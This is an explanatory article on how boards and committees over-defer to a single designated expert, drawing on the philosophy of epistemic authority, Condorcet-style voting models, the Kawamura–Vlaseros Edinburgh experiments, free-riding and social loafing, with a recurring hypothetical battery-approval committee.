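# Deference to a single trusted expert in oversight bodies

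## What counts as too much deference to an expert?

Members of a board, committee or review panel defer to a single trusted expert when they adopt the judgment of the member who knows the subject best in place of their own. That member is the body's designated expert, whom it formally names or generally treats as its authority on the subject. The designated expert might be an accountant on an audit committee or a machine-learning researcher on an AI company's board. Following the expert usually improves a body's decisions, but it can worsen them when other members know something the expert does not and the body decides without that knowledge.

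### The bodies in question

A board of directors manages a company or directs the people who do. Under the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the state where many large American companies incorporate, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting decides for the board. The board may delegate much of its power to a committee of one or more directors, which also decides by majority. Unless the company's charter gives some directors extra votes, a specialist on the board has one vote like everyone else, and any further influence comes from colleagues who choose to follow. The law supports that choice by protecting directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, employees and board committees, or on anyone else the company chose with reasonable care, in matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

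An audit committee is the board committee that oversees a company's accounting, financial reporting and financial statement audits, according to the federal definition quoted in USLegal's *Audit Committee Law and Legal Definition*. Every company on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq must have an independent audit committee or its equivalent. EY's *Explore the digital audit committee guide* traces that requirement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also gave these committees a designated expert, the audit committee financial expert. A risk committee is the committee of a bank's board that oversees the bank's risk-taking and risk management.

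Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check unaided, often with help from another AI. A programmer who must accept or reject code, with a model's critique to consult, is in much the same position as a lay director advised by an accountant. Both are responsible for the decision, though their adviser has most of the relevant knowledge.

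In a hypothetical case, a five-person committee at an electric bicycle company must approve a new battery pack for sale or delay it. Its members are a battery chemist, the company's lawyer, and the heads of purchasing, customer service and finance. The chemist has read the laboratory tests and recommends approval. The head of purchasing knows that the supplier moved production to another factory after shipping the test samples. The head of customer service knows that several trial riders use cheap chargers bought elsewhere. Neither can tell whether this matters for safety, and the chemist, who could, has not heard either fact.

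### Why following the expert is often right

Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with their own reasons once an expert has spoken. Linda Zagzebski defends the preemption view in a 2012 book. According to Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, this view holds that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it. The layperson remembers those other reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing their hurry against the fine. Zagzebski thinks this is justified when the layperson conscientiously judges that believing the authority will turn out better than working the matter out alone.

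Her main support is the track-record argument, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I form my own view first, then give the expert's view some extra weight. When the extra weight changes my mind, my error rate falls to the expert's. When I keep my own view, my error rate stays higher. I am therefore most accurate if I always defer. Zagzebski adds a comparison with rats. If a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, people asked to predict the next flash tend to say green 75 percent of the time and are right in about 62 percent of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75 percent.

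Thomas Grundmann, another defender of preemption, probably has a better argument. In *Preemptive Authority*, he asks what a school pupil should do with her everyday experience of simultaneity after learning that Einstein rejected the common-sense idea of it. Einstein has almost certainly considered that experience already, and with more skill. If the pupil adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice, and her confidence moves away from a judgment she considers better than her own. Similarly, the finance director on the battery committee may remember newspaper stories about battery fires. The chemist knows about those fires too, and much else, so the stories are no reason to discount the chemist's recommendation.

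The rival position, the total-evidence view, is that an expert's word is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, that a layperson adds to the other evidence she has. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares the expert to a witness at a trial. Nobody tells jurors that an expert's testimony settles the matter, and if it did, there would be little point in having jurors. Similarly, if the expert's word settled matters for the battery committee, there could be little point in having its four other members.

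In reply to the track-record argument, Lackey argues that a person can side with the expert every time without discarding her own reasons, if the expert's word outweighs them. She adds that "always follow the expert" is a less accurate policy than "follow the expert except when you know the expert is wrong". She also objects that someone who has set aside all her own evidence has no way to recognise an absurd claim. Grundmann answers that the evidence remains and can still make a claim feel absurd, but that this feeling is a poor guide. For example, a beginner in logic may find it obvious that an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly says it is valid.

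Grundmann has a point here. Lackey's exception for things a layperson knows is safe by definition, because what is known must be true. But she also suggests an exception for claims that look highly doubtful. This second exception helps only if laypeople are right more often than the expert in the cases where they feel such doubt, and a committee cannot assume that they are.

Defenders and critics of preemption nearly agree on the matter that counts most for committees, which is how to treat evidence the expert may not have considered. Raz's argument assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". Grundmann accepts a similar limit, holding that an expert's judgment does not displace evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert never considered. On the critics' side, Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, retells a story from the philosopher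 Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, ordered 5,500 feet and a different route, gave no reasons and took off. Jäger takes the story to suggest that the instructor did not know the trainee's reasons and that those reasons were good. Jäger also describes a moderate camp, which accepts preemption where the layperson is clueless and the expert is known to be highly reliable. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a similar rule for advice from machines, under which people should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage but hold back if, among other things, they have independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

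So the newspaper stories don't count in the battery decision on Grundmann's view and count for very little on Lackey's, while the factory move counts on both. Committee members can also tell the expert about the move, which the layperson in these arguments often can't do. If the chemist hears about the new factory, thinks it over and still recommends approval, the case for following the chemist becomes much stronger, because the recommendation now takes the move into account.

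### A definition by results

Deference to a single expert is easiest to judge by its effect on decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own, as if granting them a power of attorney. In the paper's account, deference can also be limited to certain questions. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

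Over-deference is deference that makes the body's decisions worse than they would be if members used their own knowledge as well as the expert's. A committee can over-defer even if it decides better with its expert than it would without one. A single bad outcome also doesn't prove over-deference. If nobody on the battery committee had held any evidence against the pack, approving it would have been reasonable even if it later caught fire.

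Suppose the pack is as likely to be unsafe as safe before anyone looks into it, the chemist judges correctly 80 percent of the time, each of the other four members does so 65 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. If the chemist favours approval and three of the other four lean towards delay, the chemist is still slightly more likely to be right, at about 54 percent. The others are more likely to be right only when all four disagree with the chemist, and then the odds are roughly three to one in their favour. That happens in about one decision in twenty. A committee that always follows the chemist is right 80 percent of the time, and one that departs from the chemist only in those cases is right about 82 percent of the time. On these numbers, nearly all deference is sensible and the excess is small. The excess grows if the others know more, or if one of them holds a fact,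 such as the factory move, that would change the chemist's mind.

Groups can also err by deferring too little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put AI models into teams of four, let them discuss problems for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five standard benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 percent below their best member, even when told who the expert was, because the models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which human teams reliably matched their expert once they knew who it was. Because the models compromised, though, a team with a saboteur in it lost very little performance.

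Pappu and colleagues mainly measure the gap between a team and its best member, which cannot detect over-deference. A team that copied its best member on every problem would show no gap, however much the others knew. They also calculate the score a team would reach if it gave the right answer whenever any member had it. This more demanding measure is closer to what a test for over-deference needs, though no real team could be expected to reach that score.

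### Three ways it can happen

Members may vote against what they know. For example, all four of the chemist's colleagues might lean towards delay, but each assumes that the chemist must be right, so the committee approves the pack unanimously. Economists who model committees call this obedient voting. An observer could detect it by having members write down a verdict and how confident they are in it before the chemist speaks, and then comparing those notes with the votes. The number of members who switched measures deference. They deferred too much if, over many cases, the committee's decisions were right less often than the decisions that the notes and the chemist's opinion together would have supported.

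They may also search less. The lawyer would normally ask the supplier for its current safety certificates, which name the factory. With a chemist on the committee, she doesn't ask, and if the head of purchasing had been equally relaxed, nobody would know about the move. Economists call it free-riding when people put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. An observer could count hours of preparation, documents opened, questions to management and requests for outside advice, with and without an expert on the committee. Lackey regards lost search as a serious drawback of treating experts as authorities, since a person who has looked at nothing else has very little to go on if the authority turns out to be unreliable. Yet searching less can also be a sensible way to save time. It becomes over-deference when the missing work would have improved the decision enough to justify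 the effort, and that is hard to establish outside a laboratory, because no record exists of evidence that nobody collected.

Members may also defer by saying less. The head of purchasing knows about the factory move but keeps quiet, perhaps assuming that the chemist has heard, or perhaps afraid of looking foolish in front of someone with a doctorate. To detect this, an observer would need a list of what each person knew before the meeting and a transcript of what was said. The useful measures are the share of those facts that somebody mentioned, the number of challenges to the expert, and who spoke before the expert did. Unlike obedient voting, silence also leaves the expert worse informed. If the chemist had known about the move, she might have asked for tests on cells from the new factory. The votes would still look sincere, because most members had good reason to approve based on what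 they heard in the meeting.

### What each kind of research can show

A five-to-nothing vote for approval fits all three of these stories. It also fits a committee that heard every fact and agreed.

Laboratory experiments come closest to telling them apart. The experimenter supplies the facts, knows the right answer and assigns experts to groups at random, so a consistent difference between groups can be attributed to the expert. Pappu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without naming the expert, to separate failure to recognise expertise from failure to use it. Naming the expert helped only modestly. But experiments usually involve strangers, small stakes and a single session. Volunteers also sometimes learn how often an adviser is right, such as 80 percent of the time, which no director knows about a colleague.

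Company data cover many real boards over many years. Researchers can check, for instance, whether companies with a financial expert on the audit committee later correct their published accounts less often. They can see the appointment and the outcome, but almost nothing of the meetings in between. Companies also choose their experts. A well-run company may attract better candidates, and a troubled one may recruit an expert because of its troubles. Even a clear average benefit would not show whether committees defer too much, since the expert's contribution may outweigh the harm done by the other members' silence.

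Interviews can reveal motives that no database records. The head of purchasing, for example, could explain why he said nothing. He would be less reliable on how much he would have read if there had been no chemist, and people who approved a decision with little scrutiny have some incentive to remember it differently.

Case histories draw on minutes, emails and the reports of official inquiries, and a good one can trace a single fact from the person who knew it to the meeting where nobody mentioned it. They cannot show how common such silence is, because investigators mostly write about disasters. If the cells from the new factory had been sound, there would be no record of the same silence.

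## Why can a committee do worse after hearing a good expert?

A good expert can make a committee less accurate when each member holds different evidence and all of them set it aside to vote with the expert. The committee is then only as accurate as the expert, who may be more accurate than any single member but less accurate than all of them voting on their own evidence. In simple voting models, sensible people can keep voting this way. In the main laboratory experiment on the question, committees of fifteen followed the expert in every decision.

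### Many weak opinions against one stronger one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. Suppose every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the right option, and the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem or the Miracle of Aggregation* (2021) describes the theorem as a way to turn slightly competent voters into an almost perfectly competent group.

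Small committees benefit too. If three members are each right 65 percent of the time, all three are right in 27.5 percent of cases and exactly two are right in 44.4 percent, so the majority is right about 72 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80.0 percent for seven members and 88.7 percent for fifteen.

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, added an expert to this setting. Each committee member has a private signal, which is imperfect evidence that the other members do not see. Everyone also sees an expert signal, which is a more accurate but still fallible opinion. The members all want the right answer. They vote at the same time and cannot talk to each other, and the expert does not vote.

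Suppose the expert is right 70 percent of the time and every member follows the expert's advice regardless of their own evidence. The committee is then right 70 percent of the time, however many members it has. If the members had voted on their own evidence without hearing the expert, a committee of seven would have been right 10 percentage points more often, and a committee of fifteen almost 19 points more often.

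### How many members is the expert worth?

Ignoring the expert would also waste information. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush worked out the most accurate way to combine opinions of different quality, a rule that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out. Each person's vote is weighted by their log-odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they are right. The rule assumes that errors are independent and that everyone's accuracy is known. If accuracy isn't known, the committee has to estimate it.

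A member who is right 65 percent of the time has a weight of 0.62, and an expert who is right 70 percent of the time has a weight of 0.85. The expert's opinion should therefore count about 1.4 times as much as a member's. A committee of seven should follow the expert when the members' evidence splits four to three, and overrule the expert when the evidence of five or more members points the other way. A committee that could see all the evidence and apply this rule would be right 82.1 percent of the time.

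The rule also explains why the battery committee should overrule its chemist only when all four colleagues disagree. The chemist's vote should count about 2.2 times as much as a colleague's, so a three-to-one split against the chemist, a net of two votes, is not enough.

On many committees the expert also votes. Suppose the 70 percent expert is one of the seven members, and the other six vote on their own evidence. The committee is then right 81.2 percent of the time, with the expert's vote settling any three-to-three split among the others. No other way of weighing the seven opinions does better. Whenever the other six don't tie, one side leads by at least two votes, and this expert's opinion deserves less weight than two other members' opinions combined. An ordinary majority vote therefore already gives the expert the right amount of influence, and the expert gets too much if other members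 also defer.

### Why sensible members may obey anyway

A pattern of voting is an equilibrium if no member could improve the committee's chances of deciding correctly by changing only their own vote. If six of seven members vote with the expert, the seventh cannot change the result and has no reason to vote differently. Every member voting with the expert is therefore an equilibrium, no matter how much evidence the committee ignores as a result.

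Deference to the expert can also persist when members occasionally make mistakes. Suppose members sometimes vote at random, and do so equally often whether or not their own evidence conflicts with the expert's. In the rare case that the other six split evenly, the split is no evidence of who is right, so the seventh member does best to follow the more accurate signal, their own or the expert's. But if members with contrary evidence are more likely to vote against the expert, an even split is some evidence that the expert is wrong, and the seventh member may do better to vote against the expert too.

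Voting purely on private evidence is not an equilibrium if the expert is more accurate than each member. A member's vote matters only when the other six split three to three. Their evidence then cancels out, so the member weighs their own signal, which is 65 percent accurate, against the expert's, which is 70 percent accurate. When the two conflict, the expert is right about 56 percent of the time, so the member should side with the expert. One member switching helps the committee slightly, but every member can reason the same way, and if all seven switch, the committee's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

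Kawamura and Vlaseros show that there is also an efficient equilibrium, which is the best the members can do if they all use the same strategy. Members whose private signal agrees with the expert's vote accordingly. Members whose signals conflict with the expert's choose partly at random, but they vote on their own evidence 94 percent of the time in a committee of seven and 97 percent of the time in a committee of fifteen. Everyone who votes against the expert has contrary evidence, and so do some of those who vote with the expert, so a tied vote implies that more than half of the private evidence is against the expert. This exactly offsets the expert's higher accuracy, so members with conflicting signals are indifferent between the two options and have no reason to stop choosing partly at random.

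Kawamura and Vlaseros's 2015 version of *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* also describes an equilibrium in which a fixed number of members always follow the expert and the rest never do. In a committee of seven, one such follower is enough, which gives the 81.2 percent calculated above. The members would have to agree on who follows the expert, though that version suggests that showing the expert's view to only a few members would have the same effect.

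The table gives the chance of a right decision when each member is right 65 percent of the time and a non-voting expert is right 70 percent of the time.

| Members | All vote on their own evidence | All vote with the expert | Efficient equilibrium | Best weighing of all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.8% | 70% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| 7 | 80.0% | 70% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| 15 | 88.7% | 70% | 88.8% | 89.7% |

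Even in the efficient equilibrium, the expert adds very little, so the committee has much more to lose than to gain from following this expert.

With a good enough expert, obeying outright becomes the best common strategy. This happens once the expert's accuracy reaches

q̄ = r/(1 + r), where r = (p/(1 − p))^((n+1)/2)

and n is the number of members. To see where the formula comes from, suppose nearly everyone on a committee of seven obeys, and a member with contrary evidence considers what a three-to-three split among the others would mean. The three who voted against the expert must have had contrary evidence. The three who voted with the expert reveal almost nothing, because they would probably have done so anyway. With the member's own signal, that makes four signals against the expert, which is (n+1)/2. Obeying is best only if the expert outweighs all four.

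For p = 0.65, p/(1 − p) is about 1.857. Raising it to the fourth power gives r ≈ 11.9, so q̄ is 11.9/12.9, or about 92 percent. The threshold is about 78 percent for three members and 99 percent for fifteen. The expert's opinion has to be as strong as evidence as the agreeing opinions of a bare majority of the committee, and an expert who is right 70 percent of the time falls short even with three members.

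### Testing it in Edinburgh

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran their experiment at the University of Edinburgh with 309 people. In each round a computer hid a prize in a blue or yellow box, and the committee voted on where it was. Every member earned 100 points if the majority was right and 5 points if it was wrong, regardless of their own vote.

In the two main treatments, each member saw a private signal that was right 65 percent of the time and a public signal that was right 70 percent of the time. There were six committees of seven and six of fifteen. Control committees of the same sizes saw only private signals. The instructions stated both accuracies and never used the word "expert". Each committee stayed together for sixty rounds. After every round, members learned where the prize had been and how many of them had voted for each box, so they had a chance to find a better way of voting.

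Committee members voted on their own evidence much less often than was efficient. When their private signal conflicted with the expert's public one, members of the seven-person committees followed the private signal 35 percent of the time, compared with an efficient share of 94 percent. In the fifteen-person committees, the share was 31 percent, compared with an efficient 97 percent, and it rose only from 28 percent in the first twenty rounds to 33 percent in the last twenty. Members varied widely. Of the 90 people in the larger committees, 23 always followed the public signal and four always voted on their private one.

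The committees' decisions matched the expert's public signal 98 percent of the time with seven members and 100 percent with fifteen, compared with about 67 percent in the efficient equilibrium. The match is so close because the public signal usually wins the vote even when it is wrong. In that case, about 35 percent of the private signals are wrong too, and at the rates Kawamura and Vlaseros observed, enough of the other members follow the expert to give the wrong box nearly four votes in five.

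The loss in accuracy from the public signal depended on committee size. Fifteen-member committees were right 70.0 percent of the time with the signal and 82.8 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. Only three fifteen-member committees served as controls, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the loss itself is unlikely to be due to chance, because committees that always follow the signal can't be more accurate than the signal.

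Committees of seven were right 73.9 percent of the time with the public signal and 70.0 percent without it, a difference that was not significant. The committees without the signal could have reached 79.7 percent by voting on their own evidence, but their members voted against it about 15 percent of the time for no good reason. Following the public signal kept the seven-person committees from using much of what their members knew, but it also replaced some careless voting. A real committee whose members would otherwise vote carelessly may also lose less by following its expert than the theory predicts.

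### Why did people follow the expert?

Strategic reasoning explains only part of the deference to the expert. Given how the other members actually voted on average, a member whose evidence conflicted with the expert's would have done better to vote on their own evidence. Random error doesn't explain it. In a standard model where players make random mistakes around the efficient equilibrium, members who make no mistakes when their evidence agrees with the expert's still vote on their own evidence at least half the time when the two conflict.

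Kawamura and Vlaseros ran two more treatments to narrow down the cause, both with committees of fifteen. In one, the public signal was right only 60 percent of the time, less often than each private signal. When the two conflicted, members now voted with their private signal 82 percent of the time. So members had followed the public signal earlier because it was more accurate than their own, not simply because everyone could see it.

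In the other treatment, members saw no public signal during the rounds. The researchers told them once, at the start, that the computer would put the prize in the blue box 70 percent of the time. This is mathematically the same information, but much less prominent. When their own evidence conflicted with the odds, members voted on their evidence 60 percent of the time, about twice as often as with the public signal on the screen, but 92 percent of decisions still went to the blue box. Even when the prize was in the yellow box, blue got a majority of votes on average, because some members had wrong private signals and others followed the odds. Members' behaviour may therefore have to change a great deal before a committee's decisions change much. These committees were right 81 percent of the time, but the prize happened to be in the blue box in 75 percent of rounds. Kawamura and Vlaseros estimate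 about 71 percent after correcting for that luck.

At the end of some sessions, the researchers asked participants to choose how a computer should vote for all fifteen members. It could cast each member's vote according to that member's private signal, which would make the committee right 88.7 percent of the time, or cast every vote according to the public signal. The stakes were three times those of an ordinary round. After sixty rounds with a public signal that was right 70 percent of the time, only 40 percent of participants chose the private signals. When the public signal was right 60 percent of the time, 82 percent did.

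This suggests that many people don't realise how accurate a group of mediocre judges can be. They seem to compare their own 65 percent with the expert's 70 percent and forget about the other fourteen members. The third of participants who answered both questions correctly had voted on their own evidence in 46 percent of conflicts, and the rest in 21 percent. The questions came after the voting, so some answers may reflect habits from the game. But the questions were about a computer's votes, so participants didn't have to guess what other people would do.

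Even those who understood had reason to think their own vote would make no difference, since one vote can't change the outcome if the others follow the expert. Across the three treatments with the questionnaire, only 29 percent of them expected a majority of their committee to prefer the private signals to a 70 percent public signal.

### Later experiments

*Public Information* (Invernizzi, 2020) partly repeated the Edinburgh design with committees of five at Columbia University. Participants again followed a more accurate public signal too often. Unlike in Edinburgh, they also followed it quite often when it was less accurate than their own signal. They followed it more when they saw it last, even though the order carried no information. Participants who saw the same signals but decided alone, and were paid for their own choices, followed the public signal about as often as committee members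 did. This fits the idea that people treat a committee vote as a personal decision.

*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports a different test, in which group members could hand their vote to an expert. Each group of five had one expert, and each group of fifteen had three. Experts were right 70 percent of the time, while the others' accuracy varied between 50 and 70 percent, and each person knew their own accuracy. In theory, people should delegate only if their accuracy is little better than a coin toss, below about 54 percent in the small groups and 53 percent in the large ones. Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have in theory.

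The loss was much smaller than in Edinburgh. Groups of fifteen made about 2.7 percent fewer right decisions than under plain majority voting. The researchers also simulated many repetitions of the experiment and compared the two methods in cases where they led to different decisions. Majority voting did better in 85 percent of the simulations for groups of five but only 67 percent for groups of fifteen, so the evidence of harm in the larger groups is fairly weak. Many participants still cast their own votes instead of delegating, and the large groups had three experts who could disagree, so these groups lost less of their members' evidence.

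When Mooers and colleagues let people abstain instead of delegating, they abstained about as often as they should have in theory, and the groups did about as well as under majority voting. Abstaining, like delegating, gives the expert more influence, but it also gives more to everyone else who votes. The researchers suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert when offered the chance to delegate, but are reminded of the rest of the group when offered the chance to abstain.

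*Common value elections with private information and informative priors* (Mengel and Rivas, 2017) found, with groups of four, that following shared information is often the right choice. Its example is an executive board choosing between two foreign markets after every director has read the same report. In two treatments, participants knew in advance that one option was right 95 percent of the time. Between 40 and 80 percent of voters, depending on how accurate the private signals were, voted against their own signal, and most groups still decided efficiently. In one treatment, the private signals were right between 50 and 75 percent of the time, so by the log-odds rule the shared information was worth almost six voters of middling accuracy, more than the whole group. But more accurate private signals didn't always lead to better decisions, because participants reacted too little to how good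 their own evidence was.

### How far does the result reach?

Members of most real committees can talk to each other, unlike those in the Edinburgh committees, and discussion may solve much of the problem. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Committees Work?*, members with private signals could send each other a simple message before voting. They mostly told the truth, and their groups decided better than theory predicted. On the battery committee, the head of purchasing could have told everyone, including the chemist, the news about the factory in one sentence.

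But discussion can also give one person too large an audience. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) studied groups in which a few people have evidence and can recommend an option to others who have none. Even when everyone wants the same outcome, honest recommendations can make the vote less accurate if some informed people have much larger audiences than others, because many votes then depend on one person's evidence. Their laboratory experiment supported this prediction. A designated expert, whose recommendation reaches the whole committee, is in much the same position. Discussion helps most when members share what they know before they settle on the expert's answer. Kawamura and Vlaseros point out that their model can also describe evidence that members still haven't shared after a discussion.

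Real members also don't know anyone's exact accuracy. Mooers and colleagues studied this situation with a task in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They counted the most accurate fifth of participants as experts but gave nobody exact accuracy figures. Participants judged their own accuracy correctly but substantially overestimated the experts'. Participants again delegated often, and their groups did worse than under majority voting. This suggests that the Edinburgh result doesn't depend on participants seeing the numbers 65 and 70 side by side. But judging the movement of dots is very different from judging a company's accounts, where one member may hold a fact that settles the question.

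The expert in these experiments has no interests of their own. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a lobbyist who chooses what public information to give a committee, whose members can then pay to find out more. Information that persuades one particular member deciding alone also persuades any other committee and discourages it from looking further, so adding members doesn't protect against a slanted adviser in that model. The Edinburgh committee members got their private signals for free, so the experiment couldn't show whether people do less research of their own when they have an expert.

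The choice of voting rule may not protect a committee much either. *Voting with public information* (2015) finds that a public signal introduces an inefficient equilibrium under many voting rules, in committees whose members may have both common and conflicting interests.

The size of the loss depends most on how independent the members' judgments are. Suppose fifteen members, each right 65 percent of the time, rely on the same source for half of all questions, and on those questions are all right or all wrong together. A majority is then right about 77 percent of the time, instead of 89 percent. If they share a source on four questions in five, the majority is right just under 70 percent of the time, and the committee loses nothing by following an expert who is right 70 percent of the time. Members' evidence may also overlap with the expert's, like the newspaper stories about battery fires,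 and then the committee loses less by ignoring its members' evidence.

Kawamura and Vlaseros also chose accuracy levels so that following the expert would leave the committee much less accurate than it could be. When seven members are each right 65 percent of the time, following a 70 percent expert makes the committee about 12 percentage points less accurate than weighing all the evidence in the best way. The loss falls to about 6 points with an 80 percent expert and about 1.5 with a 90 percent expert. A committee with a 90 percent expert would be right 90 percent of the time by following the expert and 80 percent by voting on its own evidence alone, so if it had to choose between the two it should follow the expert, but few boards know how accurate their expert is.

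## Do members search and speak less when one of them is the expert?

Members probably search less when a colleague is the expert, although most of the evidence for this is indirect. How much they say depends on how the committee uses its experts. Naming several members as experts on different subjects helps groups bring out facts that only one person knows. Focusing everyone's attention on a single adviser can make decisions slightly worse, at least when that adviser knows no more than the others.

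### Why read the file if the chemist has read it?

In the Edinburgh experiment, committee members received their evidence without having to work for it. Real members have to read documents and ask questions, and whoever does that work puts in all the effort while the whole committee shares the benefit. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) therefore treats information as a public good and finds that members gather less of it than would be best for the group.

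Suppose a right decision about the battery pack is worth $1,000 to each of the five committee members. A member who hasn't read the file can only guess, while one who has is right 65 percent of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. If she decided alone, reading would be worth $150 to her, because it would make her 15 percentage points more accurate. In a committee of five equals who all vote on their own reading, her vote matters only when the other four split two to two. That happens 31 percent of the time, so reading is worth about $47 to her. If she values the evening it takes at $40, she has just enough reason to do it.

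Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, give the general rule. Gathering information pays if

(x − ½) × P × V > c

where x is the member's accuracy after gathering it, P is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, V is what a right decision is worth to her, and c is the cost. P falls as the committee grows, so members of large committees have less reason to read.

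Now replace one of the five equals with the chemist, who is right 80 percent of the time and gives a view before the vote. A member who hasn't read the file no longer has to guess, because she can vote with the chemist. What she gains by reading depends on the other three members:

- If all three vote on their own evidence, she gains nothing. Her vote matters only when two of them disagree with the chemist and one agrees, and the chemist is then more likely to be right whatever she finds in the file.
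- If two or three of them follow the chemist, she also gains nothing, because the chemist's side already has a majority.
- If exactly one follows the chemist, her vote matters when the other two both disagree with the chemist. If she disagrees as well, the three of them are more likely to be right. Reading is then worth about $21.

So she won't spend a $40 evening on the file in any of these cases. This isn't necessarily over-deference. If three members read the file and one followed the chemist, the committee would be right 82 percent of the time instead of 80. That improvement is worth about $103 to the five members together, but the reading would cost $120. If only their own interests count, they are sensible to leave the work to the chemist. The calculation changes if the riders' safety counts too, or if the file contains a decisive fact the chemist has overlooked.

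Kaushik Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that free-riding can make a larger jury less accurate than a smaller one. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) rework his model in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*. Their jurors are right 75 percent of the time if they pay attention, which takes effort equal to one tenth of the value of a right verdict. Mukhopadhaya assumed that a jury always gets the verdict wrong if nobody pays attention, and on that assumption a jury of three is the most accurate. If such a jury guesses instead, a single juror is the most accurate.

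Bag and colleagues also find equilibria in which some jurors pay attention part of the time and the rest never do. In these equilibria, adding more jurors who never pay attention does not change accuracy. Designating an expert could lead a committee into a similar pattern, since everyone knows who is supposed to read the file.

Discussion increases the temptation to free-ride. Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, models jurors who learn the truth for certain if they are attentive. When they can talk before voting, one attentive juror is enough to inform everybody. If there are five jurors and the effort of being attentive is worth 5 percent of the value of a right verdict, then by Guha's formulas each juror is attentive 70 percent of the time when the jury may not talk, but only 44 percent of the time when it may. The jury is right about 97 percent of the time either way, because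 talking spreads whatever anyone has learned.

*Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies*, a theoretical paper by Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, finds similarly mixed effects in elections. Public deliberation can lead voters to rely on others to gather information, but it can also encourage informed political experts to emerge.

### Do people really free-ride on information?

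Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the theory with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 25 rounds, a group decided by majority vote whether a computer had assigned it a red or a blue jar. Before voting, each member could pay to draw a ball from the jar, and only that member saw the ball's colour. Everyone earned 100 points if the majority was right. In some sessions the ball's colour matched the jar's 70 percent of the time, and in others it always did.

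The table shows the results when a ball cost 8 points.

| Accuracy of a ball | Group size | Predicted share who pay | Actual share who paid | Predicted share of right decisions | Actual share of right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 100% | 58.2% | 78.4% | 64.5% |
| 70% | 7 | 0% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| 70% | 13 | 0% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 100% | 3 | 82.5% | 81.5% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
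| 100% | 7 | 44.7% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 95.0% |

With balls that were 70 percent accurate, nobody in a group of seven should have paid for one. Even if the other six members all guess, one vote decides the outcome only 31 percent of the time, so a ball is worth about 6 points. Yet about half of the members paid, and the decline in that share from groups of three to groups of thirteen was not statistically significant. As a result, larger groups were more accurate, contrary to the theory.

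Some people seem to want the information for its own sake, or to misjudge its value. When a ball cost 25 points, 27 percent of members in groups of three bought one, although it would have been worth only 20 points to someone deciding alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that a model with random mistakes and risk aversion fits the behaviour best.

Free-riding was much clearer when a ball revealed the jar for certain. The share who paid fell from 81.5 percent in groups of three to 55.6 percent in groups of seven, and accuracy fell from 99 to 95 percent. Certainty may have made it easier to see that somebody else's ball would be just as useful. If so, committee members may also free-ride more on a colleague they consider nearly infallible. But the experiment had no experts, so it only shows that people free-ride on each other in larger groups.

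### Social loafing

More broadly, people tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in *Social Loafing* (1993) and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, this means a typical person working alone works harder than about two thirds of people working in a group.

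People loafed when nobody could judge their individual contribution, when the task meant little to them, when they expected their colleagues to do well, and when their own work seemed to duplicate someone else's. Loafing decreased or disappeared when any of these conditions was reversed, for example when people expected their colleagues to do badly.

A designated expert gives the other members two of these reasons to loaf. They expect the expert to do well, and it feels redundant to read the same laboratory tests as the chemist. Neither reason applies to the head of purchasing when he checks where the supplier makes its cells, because the chemist won't check that. He may loaf anyway if he assumes the chemist is handling the whole decision.

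Many of the experiments used simple tasks such as clapping, shouting or thinking up uses for an object. They mostly compared people working alone with people working together, which doesn't show how much effort changes when an expert joins an existing group. The effect of 0.44 is therefore a poor estimate of how much less a director reads after an accountant joins the board.

### Facts that only one person knows

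Even members who have done their reading may not tell the others what they found. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Suppose the battery committee has to choose between pack A and pack B. All five members know the same three advantages of pack A. Pack B has five equally important advantages, but each member knows only one, and it is a different one for each member. Every member therefore knows of more advantages for A, three against one, although the committee as a whole knows of five for B and only three for A.

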